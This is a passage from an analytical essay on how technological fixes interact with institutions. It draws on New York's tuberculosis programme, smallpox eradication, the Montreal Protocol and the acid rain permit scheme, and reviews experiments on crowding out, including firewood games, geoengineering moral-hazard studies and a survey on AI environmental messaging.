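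Fading concern about TB is harder to separate from New York's lack of money. The city nearly went bankrupt in 1975 and cut services of every kind, including some that no technology had made seem unnecessary. Freudenberg, Fahs and colleagues (2006), in *The impact of New York City's 1975 fiscal crisis*, estimate that the city saved $10 billion and later spent more than $50 billion on controlling TB, HIV and homicide. The $50 billion covers three very different problems, and nobody knows how large each would have been without the cuts. The federal TB grants ended before the crisis, though, so fading concern probably did some of the damage. It can't have done all of it, because the grants ended nationwide and TB was rising much faster in New York than in the country overall.

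Antibiotics therefore seem to have made the cuts easier to defend, and the low number of cases hid the harm for several years. Neglect of the programme, combined with the fiscal crisis, HIV and homelessness, led to an epidemic. New York would probably have had a smaller epidemic with the same drugs and a working follow-up system.

### A second round of cuts

New York later cut the programme again. Treatment Action Group's *Tuberculosis in New York City* (2018), a brief from a campaigning organisation, reported that six TB clinics had closed and that the workforce had shrunk by nearly half. After inflation, funding per case fell from $54,850 in 2007 to $23,980 in 2017, so the budget shrank faster than the number of cases, which fell by a third. The group also noted that the federal share had fallen most.

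TB cases reached a low of 444 in 2020, rose to 832 in 2024 and fell to 743 in 2025. The evidence suggests that the increase since 2020 has largely different causes from the one in the 1980s. Most of the recent cases probably came from infections that people had caught years earlier or in another country. Only 77 of the patients in 2025 were born in the United States, and TB has been rising worldwide. Genetic tests closely matched 14% of the 2025 cases to another case, which is a sign of recent spread. In 1991, an older and less precise test put 37% of patients in clusters of matching cases.

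The follow-up system is also in much better condition than it was in 1988. Of the patients counted in 2024, 83% completed treatment and 7% were lost to follow-up. The New York City Health Department now observes most patients in directly observed therapy at least partly by video, which saves them visits and lets each health worker see more people. But the department has only three clinics left, and in 2024 it evaluated 68% of the people exposed to the most infectious patients, below the national target of 90%. The second round of cuts seems to have left a smaller institution that still does its most important job, although it has less capacity to handle another large rise in cases.

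### Smallpox

WHO's intensified smallpox programme began in 1967, after its planners had seen the malaria campaign go wrong. According to Nájera and colleagues, the planners fitted each national programme into the country's own health services, set out principles and examples instead of detailed orders, and kept research going throughout.

The original plan for eradicating smallpox was to vaccinate nearly everyone. In late 1966 William Foege, an American doctor in eastern Nigeria, didn't have enough vaccine for that, so he used missionaries with radios to locate cases, then vaccinated the people around them. Smallpox stopped spreading there within months, although fewer than half the people had received the vaccine. This method, called surveillance and containment, became central to the campaign. In India, health workers went from house to house with a picture of the rash, asking whether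 anyone had seen it.

An example with invented numbers shows why the method works. Suppose each person with smallpox would infect five others if nobody were immune. Vaccinating 60% of the population cuts that to two, so the disease keeps spreading. Vaccination alone would have to protect more than 80% of people to stop it. But if local workers find outbreaks early enough to prevent 60% of the remaining infections, by isolating patients and vaccinating their contacts, each case infects only 0.8 others on average and the outbreak dies out. If the workers prevented the same share of infections in an unvaccinated population, each case would still infect two others. At these rates, stopping the disease takes both the vaccine and the health workers, which makes smallpox a clear case of complementarity.

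The last natural case of smallpox occurred in Somalia in 1977, and WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980. Countries then stopped vaccinating against it, and doctors gradually lost the ability to recognise it. This atrophy did little harm because the disease was gone. The remaining risk comes mainly from laboratories. In 1978 a woman in Birmingham, England, died of smallpox after the virus escaped from one. Governments have kept some vaccine in reserve, and in 2022 a newer smallpox vaccine helped control outbreaks of mpox, a related disease.

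How much general capacity the campaign left behind is less certain. WHO's programme to immunise children against other diseases, begun in 1974, drew on people and methods from the smallpox work. But a worker who can recognise the distinctive smallpox rash can't necessarily identify measles or polio, and the temporary teams that searched villages for smallpox had no further reason to meet. Countries that ran the work through their ordinary health services probably kept more of that capacity than those that relied on visiting teams.

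### How much the diseases explain

The smallpox campaign's planners respected local institutions and the malaria campaign's planners didn't. This may not fully explain why the smallpox campaign succeeded, because the disease itself was also much easier to defeat than malaria.

| | Malaria | Tuberculosis | Smallpox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people carry it unnoticed? | Yes, some have no symptoms | Yes, it can stay dormant for years | Rarely, since patients develop a visible rash |
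| What must people keep doing? | Spray houses once or twice a year, or use other protection | See each patient through months of treatment | Vaccinate once for years of protection |
| Can it escape the technology? | Mosquitoes and parasites become resistant | Bacteria become resistant | Resistance to the vaccine never became a problem |
| When can the work stop? | When local conditions no longer support it | Not while it exists elsewhere | When the last outbreak ends |

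A perfectly organised malaria campaign in the 1960s would probably still have failed in much of tropical Africa, because nobody knew how to stop transmission there. If the smallpox programme had made all the same mistakes as the malaria one, it might still have succeeded, only more slowly. The three campaigns differed in disease, technology and organisation, so comparing them can't show how much each difference mattered.

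Comparisons within one disease are more useful than comparisons between diseases. New York had the same main tuberculosis antibiotics in 1988 and 1994, and it still had HIV and homelessness, but its results improved sharply once health workers started watching patients take their pills. Differences between the diseases probably explain why people could stop working on smallpox but had to keep working on malaria and TB. Institutions had more influence over whether that work continued.

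Childhood vaccination suggests that countries can sustain disease control after cases become rare. Measles returns when vaccination lapses. Parents who have never seen the disease have less reason to worry about it, yet many countries have kept vaccination rates high for decades. Cohen and colleagues recommend running malaria control the same way, as a routine service with a long-term budget that doesn't depend on how many people fell ill the previous year.

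## The ozone treaty and acid rain controls

The smallpox campaign needed both a vaccine and people who could find outbreaks. Governments also combined technology and institutions to control the chemicals that thin the ozone layer and, in the United States, the sulphur dioxide that causes acid rain. Both sets of institutions have lasted for more than 30 years.

### Why no state wanted to act alone

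Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, stable gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that blocks harmful ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, now called the ozone hole. Because CFCs spread through the whole atmosphere, a state that gave them up would pay the full cost of doing so but share the benefit with every other state.

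Substitutes lower that cost. Suppose there are 20 similar states, and that each state's cut is worth 1 to every state, including itself.

| Cost of cutting | A state that cuts alone | Each state if all 20 cut |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | loses 4 | gains 15 |
| 2 | loses 1 | gains 18 |
| 0.5 | gains 0.5 | gains 19.5 |

If a substitute brings the cost down to 0.5, each state will cut in its own interest and nobody needs a treaty. At a cost of 2, the collective-action problem remains, but a small payment or penalty is enough to solve it.

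### How the Montreal Protocol works

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, and every country has since ratified it. At first it only required richer countries to halve their use of five CFCs by about 1999. It became much stronger because governments kept learning which uses they could give up, and because they made it costly to stay out.

Much of that learning takes place in the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel and its committees, where company engineers, officials and academics report on which uses have a workable substitute. Electronics firms, for example, cleaned circuit boards with a CFC until engineers found other cleaners, and methods of soldering that left nothing to clean. Edward Parson, who wrote a history of the treaty, argues that companies sent good people because what they learned there helped the companies' own business. A company might exaggerate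 how hard a chemical is to replace, but a rival that sells the replacement has a reason to object.

The panel also estimates how much money poorer countries will need, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026). It doesn't make the decisions. At a meeting recorded by the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office, one member stressed that the panel's advice was always policy-neutral.

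The money comes from the Multilateral Fund, which richer countries set up in 1990 to pay the extra cost of switching. China and India joined the treaty only after governments agreed on the fund. In the example, a state facing a cost of 2 needs a payment of just over 1 to make cutting worthwhile, and its cut is worth 19 to the others. The fund builds institutions as well as factories, since it also pays for small ozone offices in more than 140 developing countries.

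Its latest budget is little more than half the low end of the panel's initial estimate. That estimate was $1.28 billion to $1.75 billion for 2027–29, according to Refindustry's *ABRAVA tracks Montreal Protocol talks affecting Brazil's HVACR sector* (2026). In November 2026 governments agreed on $695 million, including $335 million carried over from earlier years. The Ozone Secretariat nonetheless calls this adequate.

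Members also may not trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty. Suppose, in the example, that an outsider loses 0.1 for each member that refuses to trade with it. With five members, an outsider would lose 0.5 by staying out and 1 by joining, so it stays out. With 15 members, it would lose 1.5 by staying out, so it joins. A trade ban can therefore do little at first and become very effective once enough countries belong.

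Governments can tighten the limits on a chemical the treaty already covers without asking every country to ratify the change, but adding a new group of chemicals requires ratification.

| Year | Main change |
|---|---|
| 1987 | Richer countries to halve five CFCs by about 1999 |
| 1990 | CFCs to end by 2000 in richer countries and 2010 in poorer ones |
| 1992 | Richer countries to end CFCs by 1996; first limits on HCFCs, the early substitutes |
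| 2007 | Faster end to HCFCs |
| 2016 | Kigali Amendment: cuts of 80–85% in HFCs, the next substitutes |

The last three rows are mostly about the substitutes. HCFCs damage ozone too, though less than CFCs. HFCs don't damage ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases, and by 2016 their use was growing by 10–15% a year, mainly because they were replacing the older chemicals. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that 175 of the treaty's 198 parties have ratified the amendment and that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023. Each substitute created a new problem, as Weinberg had warned, but an institution was still there to deal with it.

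### Illegal CFC-11

Manufacturers used CFC-11 mainly to make insulating foam. Countries had reported almost no production since 2006, so scientists expected emissions to decline slowly as old foam and refrigerators leaked their remaining CFC-11. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the fall in the atmospheric concentration had slowed by about half after 2012. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, and concluded that somebody was probably making CFC-11 again.

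They already knew roughly where the CFC-11 was coming from. The gap between concentrations in the northern and southern hemispheres had widened, so the source was in the north, and air samples from Hawaii pointed to eastern Asia. That July the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaigning organisation, reported that 18 Chinese foam companies had admitted using CFC-11. The treaty's tightening limits had made the legal substitute, an HCFC, scarcer and more expensive, which made cheating more profitable.

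In May 2019, Matthew Rigby and colleagues reported that eastern China had emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more of the banned gas CFC-11 in 2014–17 than in 2008–12, mostly from Shandong and Hebei provinces. They based this estimate on wind models and frequent measurements from a South Korean and a Japanese island. The increase in eastern China accounted for at least 40–60% of the global rise. Nobody could locate the rest, because few stations elsewhere were close enough to other possible sources.

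China inspected more than 1,000 companies and closed some illegal production sites. It reported seizing far less CFC-11 than the measurements implied and said it had found no large-scale production. Montzka and colleagues found that global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000 tonnes, close to the average for 2008–12. The timing suggests that exposure and enforcement worked, although foam made with the illegal CFC-11 will leak it for decades.

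The treaty's own reporting system had missed the problem because it relies on countries to declare what they make. Scientists noticed it, but the first report was published about six years after the rise began. Correction took only about another year. National research budgets paid for most of the measurements, so the treaty depended on monitoring that it didn't control. It was also partly luck that two good stations lay downwind of the main source.

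Governments have not yet filled the gaps. The Ozone Secretariat reports that at their November 2026 meeting they discussed new stations in poorly covered regions but couldn't agree on how to run them. They also faced another mismatch, with more HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas, in the atmosphere than countries' reports can explain. IISD, a research institute that follows the negotiations, says differences between measured and reported emissions were one of the more contentious issues at the 2025 meeting. In 2026 governments encouraged one another to share data voluntarily and asked for more analysis, which is a weaker response than the one to CFC-11, even though they again know that something is wrong.

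### How ozone recovery stands

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme sponsor a scientific assessment of ozone depletion every four years. The 2022 assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if policies stayed in place, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The next assessment's full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

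The size of the ozone hole in a single year is weak evidence of the trend. WMO (2026) reports that the 2025 Antarctic hole was the fourth- or fifth-weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, because unusual winds kept a large area of air very cold. NOAA (2026) quotes a scientist who estimates that it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still at their 2000 peak. That estimate is better evidence for the treaty than the size of the hole in either year, because it compares the same weather with and without the reduction in chemicals.

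The ozone layer may recover more slowly than the 2022 dates suggest. The treaty exempts chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, trace this exemption to an assumption that only 0.5% of the material would escape. Leaks of these chemicals and debris from spacecraft could together delay recovery by up to a decade, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). Negotiators discussed the exempt uses in November 2025 but could not agree, Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) reports.

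Success may also be making the institution harder to fund, as it did with tuberculosis in New York. The network of ground stations that tracks the ozone layer is shrinking, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). Satellites can't fully replace the stations, because scientists use ground measurements to check satellite readings. In July 2026 the Ozone Secretariat also warned governments that its cash could fall below the required reserve by 2031. Tight public budgets, rather than less interest in ozone, could explain both the shrinking network and the possible shortfall.

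### Sulphur dioxide in the United States

Burning coal releases sulphur dioxide, which turns into acid in the air and can fall on lakes and forests hundreds of miles away. Power stations in the Midwest saved money by burning high-sulphur coal, while much of the damage occurred in the north-eastern states and Canada. The Clean Air Act of 1970 led to limits on pollution near the ground, which made this problem worse because many power companies responded by building taller chimneys. These cleaned the local air by sending the sulphur further downwind.

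In 1990 Congress created the Acid Rain Program, which limited total sulfur dioxide emissions from power plants. The limit would reach 8.95 million tons a year by 2010, about half the 1980 level of emissions. Each plant received permits to emit a certain number of tons and could sell them, buy more or save them for later. The program began in 1995 with 110 high-emitting plants and expanded in 2000 to nearly all sizeable ones.

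A company could install scrubbers, which spray the exhaust gas with water and limestone and remove 90% or more of the sulphur dioxide. It could also switch to low-sulphur coal, much of it from Wyoming. Permits let each company choose. Suppose two plants emit 100 tons each and have 60 one-ton permits each, and that cutting a ton costs $200 at the first and $600 at the second. If each cuts 40 tons, the total cost is $32,000. If the first cuts 80 tons and sells its 40 spare permits to the second, total emissions are the same but the cost is $16,000. At $400 a permit, each plant is $8,000 better off.

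This works only if each ton of emissions is matched by a permit. The law therefore required most plants to install continuous monitors in their chimneys and report hourly figures to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). When a monitor failed, the plant had to fill the gap with high estimates, so it gained nothing from the failure. Nearly every plant complied with the law. For each ton over its permits, a plant paid a fixed fine, originally $2,000, and lost one permit from the following year.

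The rules also changed the technology. The economist David Popp found that scrubber inventions before 1990 mostly made the equipment cheaper to run, whereas later ones also removed more sulphur. Earlier rules had given companies little reason to remove more than the required percentage of sulphur, but under the permit system every extra ton removed was worth money.

| Year | Sulphur dioxide from power stations in the programme (million tons) |
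|---|---|
| 1980 | 17.3 |
| 1990 | 15.7 |
| 2000 | 11.2 |
| 2007 | 8.9 |
| 2010 | about 5 |
| 2019 | about 1 |

The programme caused only part of the decline in these EPA figures. Congress had deregulated the railways in 1980, which made Wyoming coal cheaper in the Midwest, and the economists Richard Schmalensee and Robert Stavins note that emissions would have fallen somewhat for that reason alone. After 2005, other pollution rules and cheap natural gas caused much of the decline. The programme's effect was clearest in 1995, when emissions dropped sharply and the plants in the first phase emitted about 40% less than their permits allowed, partly to save permits for later.

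Court rulings and newer rules drove the price of a permit down from more than $1,000 in 2005 to less than a dollar in 2012. But the monitors stayed in the chimneys, so regulators could still measure emissions after the permit market declined. The EPA used the same methods in later programmes against other pollutants.

### Was ozone simply an easier problem?

Ozone depletion was easier to address than climate change. A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. The EPA estimated in the late 1980s that controls would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it more than $1.3 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing skin cancer, even if no other country acted. By that estimate, the United States, the largest user, could justify cutting CFCs without a treaty. Substitutes for CFCs also removed the cause of the damage, unlike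 solar geoengineering, which would reflect sunlight while greenhouse gases stayed in the air.

Fossil fuels, by contrast, power most of the world's transport and heavy industry, and some countries' economies depend on selling them. Acid rain was also easier to control than climate change because one national government could impose the limit and collect the fines, and no such authority exists for the climate.

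CFC substitutes were partly a result of regulation. DuPont largely stopped looking for them around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely. In 1986 it said it could have them ready in about five years if regulation created a market. Without a treaty, even an easy problem could go unsolved for a decade. The United States and a few other countries had banned most CFC spray cans in the late 1970s, but many countries kept using them although alternatives existed, and world CFC production was growing again by the mid-1980s.

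Climate policy now offers a partial test, because some substitutes have become cheap. More than 90% of new renewable power projects produce electricity more cheaply than their fossil equivalents, according to *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery* (2026), a statement from the UN's climate office (UNFCCC). Yet governments at the 2026 climate summit failed to agree on its main political decision, so cheap substitutes evidently aren't enough to produce agreement. They may also make agreement less necessary for electricity, where many states are now in the bottom row of the table and gain by switching on their own. The UNFCCC credits cooperation under its own treaties with cutting expected warming from well over 4°C to about 2.6°C if countries keep all their pledges, but cheaper technology must account for some of that difference.

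Comparing cases within the ozone treaty is fairer, because the institution stays the same while the problem changes. Governments ended nearly all reported production of CFCs, which had good substitutes and few producers. The same governments, with the same panels and fund, have not agreed on limits for chemicals used as raw materials. The difficulty of the problem clearly matters a great deal. The treaty probably made the most difference for problems of moderate difficulty, where a substitute existed but cost slightly more than any one country wanted to pay.

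## Experiments on whether an outside solution reduces people's own effort

Substitutes for CFCs made it easier for governments to cooperate, but an outside solution can also give people a reason to stop contributing, which economists call crowding out. This effect is hard to isolate in historical cases, so experimenters have tested whether people contribute less in response to a government rule, a proposed technology for cooling the planet, or good news about AI.

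### A firewood game in Colombia

*Local Environmental Control and Institutional Crowding-Out* (Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis, 1999) describes a game played in the summer of 1998 by 112 people from three rural areas of Colombia. The players lived near forests or mangroves that supplied their wood, and most knew that cutting trees made their river water worse. In groups of eight, each player privately decided how many months of the year, up to eight, to spend collecting firewood, and earned a wage in the remaining months.

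Firewood paid better than wages, but collecting it eroded the soil and spoiled the water for everyone. If a player collected for x months and the whole group for S months, the player's points for the round were:

(4/16,810) × [1,372.8 − S²/2 + 97.2x − 1.6x² + 30(8 − x)]²

The term with S is water quality, which falls at an increasing rate as the total rises. The terms with x are the value of the firewood, and the last term is wages. If everybody collects for one month, each player gets 645 points, the best result for the group. If all eight players care only about their own points, they each collect for six months and get 155. If seven players collect for two months each, the eighth gains 124 points by collecting for eight months instead of three, and each of the others loses 71.

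All 14 groups first played at least eight rounds without talking. Nine groups could then talk for three minutes between rounds. The other five got a rule that nobody should collect for more than one month. In each round, a monitor had a 50% chance of checking one of the eight players, who lost 100 points for every month over the limit. Each player therefore had a 1 in 16 chance of being checked, and lost an average of 6.25 points for each extra month. This penalty was too small to make a selfish player obey the rule, but large enough to bring eight selfish players down from six months to five and raise their earnings by 73%.

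Cardenas and colleagues measured regard for others by how much less firewood people collected than would have been best for them personally, given what the rest of the group did.

| Months below the selfish choice | Groups that got the rule | Groups that could talk |
|---|---|---|
| Last three rounds before the change | 3.53 | 3.19 |
| First three rounds after it | 4.96 | 4.07 |
| Last three rounds after it | 1.66 | 4.37 |

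The rule worked at first, with players collecting for less than two months on average in the first round. But they soon learned how small the risk was and saw others breaking the rule. By the last three rounds they were back to 4.13 months, about the same as before the rule, and their earnings had fallen from 403 points a round to 366. In the groups that could talk, collecting fell from 4.39 months to 3.53 and stayed down, and earnings rose from 370 to 471.

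The table probably overstates the loss of regard for others. The fine lowers the amount a selfish player would collect, so the gap between that amount and players' actual collection would shrink even if they collected as much as before. Earnings are a better guide. One of the five groups became much more cooperative under the rule, but earnings in the other four fell from 373 points to 296. If these players had collected for five months each, fines would have taken about 25 points a round, so most of the fall must have come from taking more wood. The rule seems to have made those four groups less cooperative, but they contained only 32 people. Some of the change could also have come from playing more rounds, since no group kept playing without either the rule or the talks for comparison.

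The outside solution in this experiment was a regulation, not a technology. A rule signals that an official is now responsible for the forest and that villagers are under suspicion. A machine that supplied clean water might also make villagers feel that the forest was no longer their job, but it wouldn't imply that they were under suspicion. The machine might also work, whereas this rule was deliberately too weak to. The experiment is therefore better evidence about badly enforced rules, like those of the Nepalese officials who took over canals on tiny budgets, than about technological fixes.

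### Games with a technology in reserve

Solar geoengineering, which would reflect some sunlight back into space, is a closer parallel. The best-known proposal is to spray fine particles into the upper atmosphere. This looks cheap and fast, but it could harm the ozone layer or change rainfall. Many critics fear that the mere prospect of it will weaken efforts to cut emissions. They usually call this moral hazard, a term from insurance, where a homeowner takes less care because the insurer will pay for a fire. In climate policy it is also called mitigation deterrence.

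Researchers have tested this fear with collective-risk dilemmas, games in which a group has to pay into a common fund or its members risk losing what they have left. *Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering* (Cherry, Kroll and colleagues, 2022) describes a version played by 120 students in groups of three. Each student had 100 tokens a round, and the more they invested in mitigation (emission cuts), the less everybody lost. From the sixth round, about half of the students could also use geoengineering to limit their losses. Any member could choose a level of geoengineering at no cost, and the highest level chosen applied to all three. Too much was harmful, and members differed in how much suited them.

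In the first five rounds, both sets of students invested about 48 tokens in mitigation. In the next ten, those without geoengineering invested 32.6 on average, and those with it invested 41.0, which was about a quarter more but still below the starting level. Students with geoengineering may have invested more because they feared how other players would use it. Groups used about 25% more geoengineering than was best for them, usually because the member who wanted the most set the level. The others could reduce the need for it by investing more at the start.

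Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy (2023), in *Climate cooperation with risky solar geoengineering*, varied how likely the geoengineering technology was to work. Their 104 participants played in groups of four, with 200 tokens per group. Each token contributed to a shared fund protected 1% of every member's remaining tokens, so 100 tokens gave full protection. If a group contributed less than that, any member could use the technology for free. Everyone in the group kept all their remaining tokens if it worked and lost them all if it failed.

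| Chance that the technology works | Average paid in by the group | Groups that reached full protection | Members who used it when their group fell short |
|---|---|---|---|
| No technology available | 77.9 | 8% | – |
| 10% | 95.0 | 39% | 7% |
| 30% | 92.3 | 33% | 3% |
| 50% | 93.2 | 36% | 15% |
| 90% | 65.4 | 8% | 80% |

Having access to a risky technology made groups much more likely to protect themselves fully. Members had good reason to worry about one another, because if each of four members has a 15% chance of using the technology, nearly half of all groups will contain at least one who does. When the technology had a 90% chance of success, the extra effort disappeared, and contributions were lower than without the technology, though the difference was not statistically significant.

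Paying in less was also sensible in that last case. If each member starts with 50 tokens, full protection costs 25 each and leaves them 25. If nobody pays in and somebody uses a technology that works nine times out of ten, each member ends up with 45 on average. Players who still paid in a total of 65 tokens were more cautious than their own interests required. Less effort is harmful only if the outside solution is worse than people think, or if they will need the habit of cooperating later.

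The latest experiment in this series confirms that the quality of the technology matters. Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy (2026), in *Climate Intervention and Mitigation*, varied how well geoengineering worked and how certain its effects were. Having geoengineering as an option generally increased mitigation, but mitigation fell significantly as the technology became more effective and more certain. Players who stood to gain most from it tended to mitigate less, while those it could hurt mitigated more. An AI system with a good record is more like effective geoengineering than risky geoengineering, so the reassuring results for the risky kind may not apply to it.

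### Telling the public about geoengineering

Most other studies give people a text about geoengineering and see whether they become less willing to support emission cuts. In the largest, *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement*, Merk and Wagner instead paid for Facebook posts in the name of a large American environmental organisation. About 340,000 people saw the posts across three experiments. Some posts were about cutting emissions, and others were about solar geoengineering or removing carbon dioxide from the air. Merk and Wagner measured whether people "liked" the organisation's page or signed up for its newsletter.

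In the first experiment, calling geoengineering part of a "rational" or "sensible" climate policy did not significantly change the number of likes. Only a hostile post about "Big Oil" had clear effects, which were opposite for liberals and conservatives. In the newsletter experiment, however, 2.06% of liberals signed up after a post about cutting emissions, compared with 0.89% to 1.32% after the other posts. Moderates also signed up less after the other posts, while conservatives showed no significant difference. When the researchers used the same posts to ask for likes, the results were mixed.

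The fall in newsletter sign-ups looks like crowding out, and Merk and Wagner describe it that way, but it has other possible explanations. The post about cutting emissions was shorter and dealt with a more familiar subject. Some of the other posts asked people to support the organisation's work on geoengineering, so liberals who ignored them may have been rejecting geoengineering rather than losing interest in emission cuts. Likes and sign-ups also take very little effort.

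*Moral hazards and solar radiation management* (Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo, 2024) reports a more careful experiment, whose purpose was hidden from participants. The 2,284 Americans who took part each received three short texts. Two were about abortion and gene editing, and the third was about solar geoengineering, ordinary emission cuts or racism, depending on the group. Participants earned up to 30 pence by answering questions about the texts, and could then keep the money or give it to one of three charities.

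| | Read about geoengineering | Read about emission cuts | Read about racism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave to the climate charity | 15.4% | 14.3% | 14.8% |
| Clicked on a climate petition | 15.3% | 16.2% | 15.8% |
| Support for a carbon tax (1 to 5) | 3.71 | 3.81 | 3.80 |
| Intention to cut own emissions (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 3.45 | 3.29 |

Reading about geoengineering had no significant effect on any of these. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo calculated that they could rule out a change of about 5 percentage points or more in the share of people who donated. But a fall from 15% to 10% would mean losing a third of the donors, and the study can't rule out a somewhat smaller loss.

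Antoan, Chiang and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support for Emissions*, tested whether reading about spraying particles into the upper atmosphere changes support for climate policies. They divided 2,509 US residents into four groups, who read about this technique, emission cuts, both or neither. Average support for eight policies, including a carbon tax and stricter fuel standards, did not change significantly. Reading about the technique weakened people's belief that technology could solve global warming without large emission cuts, by about 0.14 standard deviations, which suggests that they found the technique alarming rather than comforting.

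In that study, people became less optimistic about technology, but their support for climate policy hardly changed, so the two may be only loosely connected. An earlier American study by Kaitlin Raimi and colleagues found that reading about geoengineering could reduce support for emission cuts, though the size of the effect depended on how the text described it. But in Germany, people who had read about geoengineering were more willing to invest in reducing emissions. A balanced text of a few paragraphs seems to have little effect either way, but companies rarely describe the technology they sell in a balanced way, and stronger claims might have more effect.

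### Governments and firms as the ones who wait

These studies may miss moral hazard because they measure public opinion. In an online discussion of the results of Antoan and colleagues, Olaf Corry objected that elites are likely to decide how geoengineering affects emissions, and that public opinion has little influence. Most Americans already tell pollsters they want faster emission cuts, but this hasn't produced them. A government could use the prospect of geoengineering to justify delay even if no voters changed their minds.

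Some evidence suggests that people in charge behave differently from the public. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo describe a climate game by Andrews, Delton and Kline in which players in the role of citizens showed no moral hazard, but players in the role of policymakers expected citizens to show it. An institution could therefore change its policy because of a public reaction that never happens. However, Merk and Wagner mention an earlier survey in which ordinary people showed moral hazard and experts didn't.

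Climate negotiators are divided over whether solar geoengineering would weaken efforts to cut emissions. *The strategic and governance implications of solar radiation modification* (Cherry, Kallbekken et al., 2024) reports a survey of 871 people who had attended UN climate conferences. Among those who opposed using solar geoengineering in a climate emergency, 68% thought it would crowd out emission cuts. Among those in favour, 61% thought it would buy time to make those cuts, which was also Weinberg's defence of technological fixes. Only 4.4% of the people the researchers contacted took part, and delegates' predictions about other governments don't show what their own governments would do.

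*Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering*, an essay on Gernot Wagner's website, calls the crowding-out effect "clearly real" and predicts that vested interests will exploit it. This is compatible with the weak results on Facebook, because an oil company can give a minister a respectable reason to postpone a decision without persuading the public that geoengineering works.

McLaren and Markusson make the best-known historical argument of this kind in *The co-evolution of technological promises, modelling, policies and climate change targets*. They divide climate policy since about 1990 into five periods, each with its own promised technologies and way of stating the target.

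| Period, marked by a climate summit | How governments stated the target | Prominent technological promises |
|---|---|---|
| Rio, 1992 | Stabilise greenhouse gases | Nuclear power, energy efficiency, forests |
| Kyoto, 1997 | Percentage cuts in emissions | Efficiency, switching fuels, capturing carbon at power stations |
| Copenhagen, 2009 | A maximum concentration in the air | Carbon capture, including at plants that burn crops or wood |
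| Durban and Doha, 2011–12 | A total budget for emissions | Removing carbon dioxide from the air later |
| Paris, 2015 | A maximum temperature | More carbon removal, with solar geoengineering perhaps next |

These promises lead to delay through the computer models that governments use to find the cheapest way to meet a target, because the models discount future costs. Suppose that cutting a tonne of carbon dioxide costs $100 today, while removing a tonne in 50 years will cost $300. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the future $300 counts as only about $26, so postponing the work is cheaper in the model. McLaren and Markusson stress that modellers and engineers may have made their promises in good faith. But if the technology then fails to arrive, the emissions have already happened, and meeting the target seems to require an even more ambitious technology.

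Carbon capture is their clearest example. Few power stations ever installed it, but governments let companies build new fossil-fuel plants on the understanding that the plants were "ready" for it. The promise of a fix did practical damage before the fix existed, and expecting AI could similarly lead employers to stop training people too early.

This history shows that promises and delay occurred together, but not that one caused the other. Governments had other reasons to avoid expensive and unpopular policies, and without carbon capture they might have found another excuse. Most of the national examples also come from Britain, and *Research on Solar Climate Intervention Is the Best Defense Against Moral Hazard*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, uses Britain to argue the opposite. British leaders received a detailed briefing on solar geoengineering in 2009 and remained among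 the best-informed in the world. Yet in 2019 Britain strengthened its legal target for 2050 from an 80% cut in emissions to net zero. A target is only another promise, but it is hard to explain why Britain strengthened this one if knowing about geoengineering makes governments relax.

Solar and wind power also pose a difficulty for the argument, because they too were once only promised technologies and have since become cheap. In the same online discussion, Mike MacCracken, who has worked on climate change for 50 years, argued that their low cost makes a return to coal and oil unlikely whatever happens with geoengineering. Corry replied that existing investments and fossil-fuel companies' lobbying power would still slow the transition. Promised technologies evidently don't all lead to the same result, so a fair test would have to include the ones that worked.

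### Good news about AI and support for regulation

*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports the most direct experiment on AI, which concerns AI's effect on the environment. In it, 2,142 Americans answered questions after reading a favourable message, an unfavourable message or no message.

The favourable message was that AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050, and by much more if combined with efficiency policies and clean power. The unfavourable one compared the electricity AI might use with the consumption of whole countries. Some readers were told that the figures came from a scientist and others that they came from the news, but the source made little difference.

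People then gave answers on scales from −100 to 100.

| | Average with no message | Change after good news | Change after bad news |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the environment | 8.5 | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| AI companies should face stricter environmental regulation | 41.7 | −4.2 | +5.4 |
| Government should subsidise AI-controlled heating and cooling | not given here | +15.4 | −6.3 |

The 4.2-point fall in support for regulation is the result closest to crowding out, but the evidence for it is weak. If good news had no effect, chance would still produce a fall this large about 7% of the time, so the result misses the usual 5% standard. Among people who read the message as news, the fall was 6.0 points and met that standard. Even after good news, support for regulation stayed well above zero.

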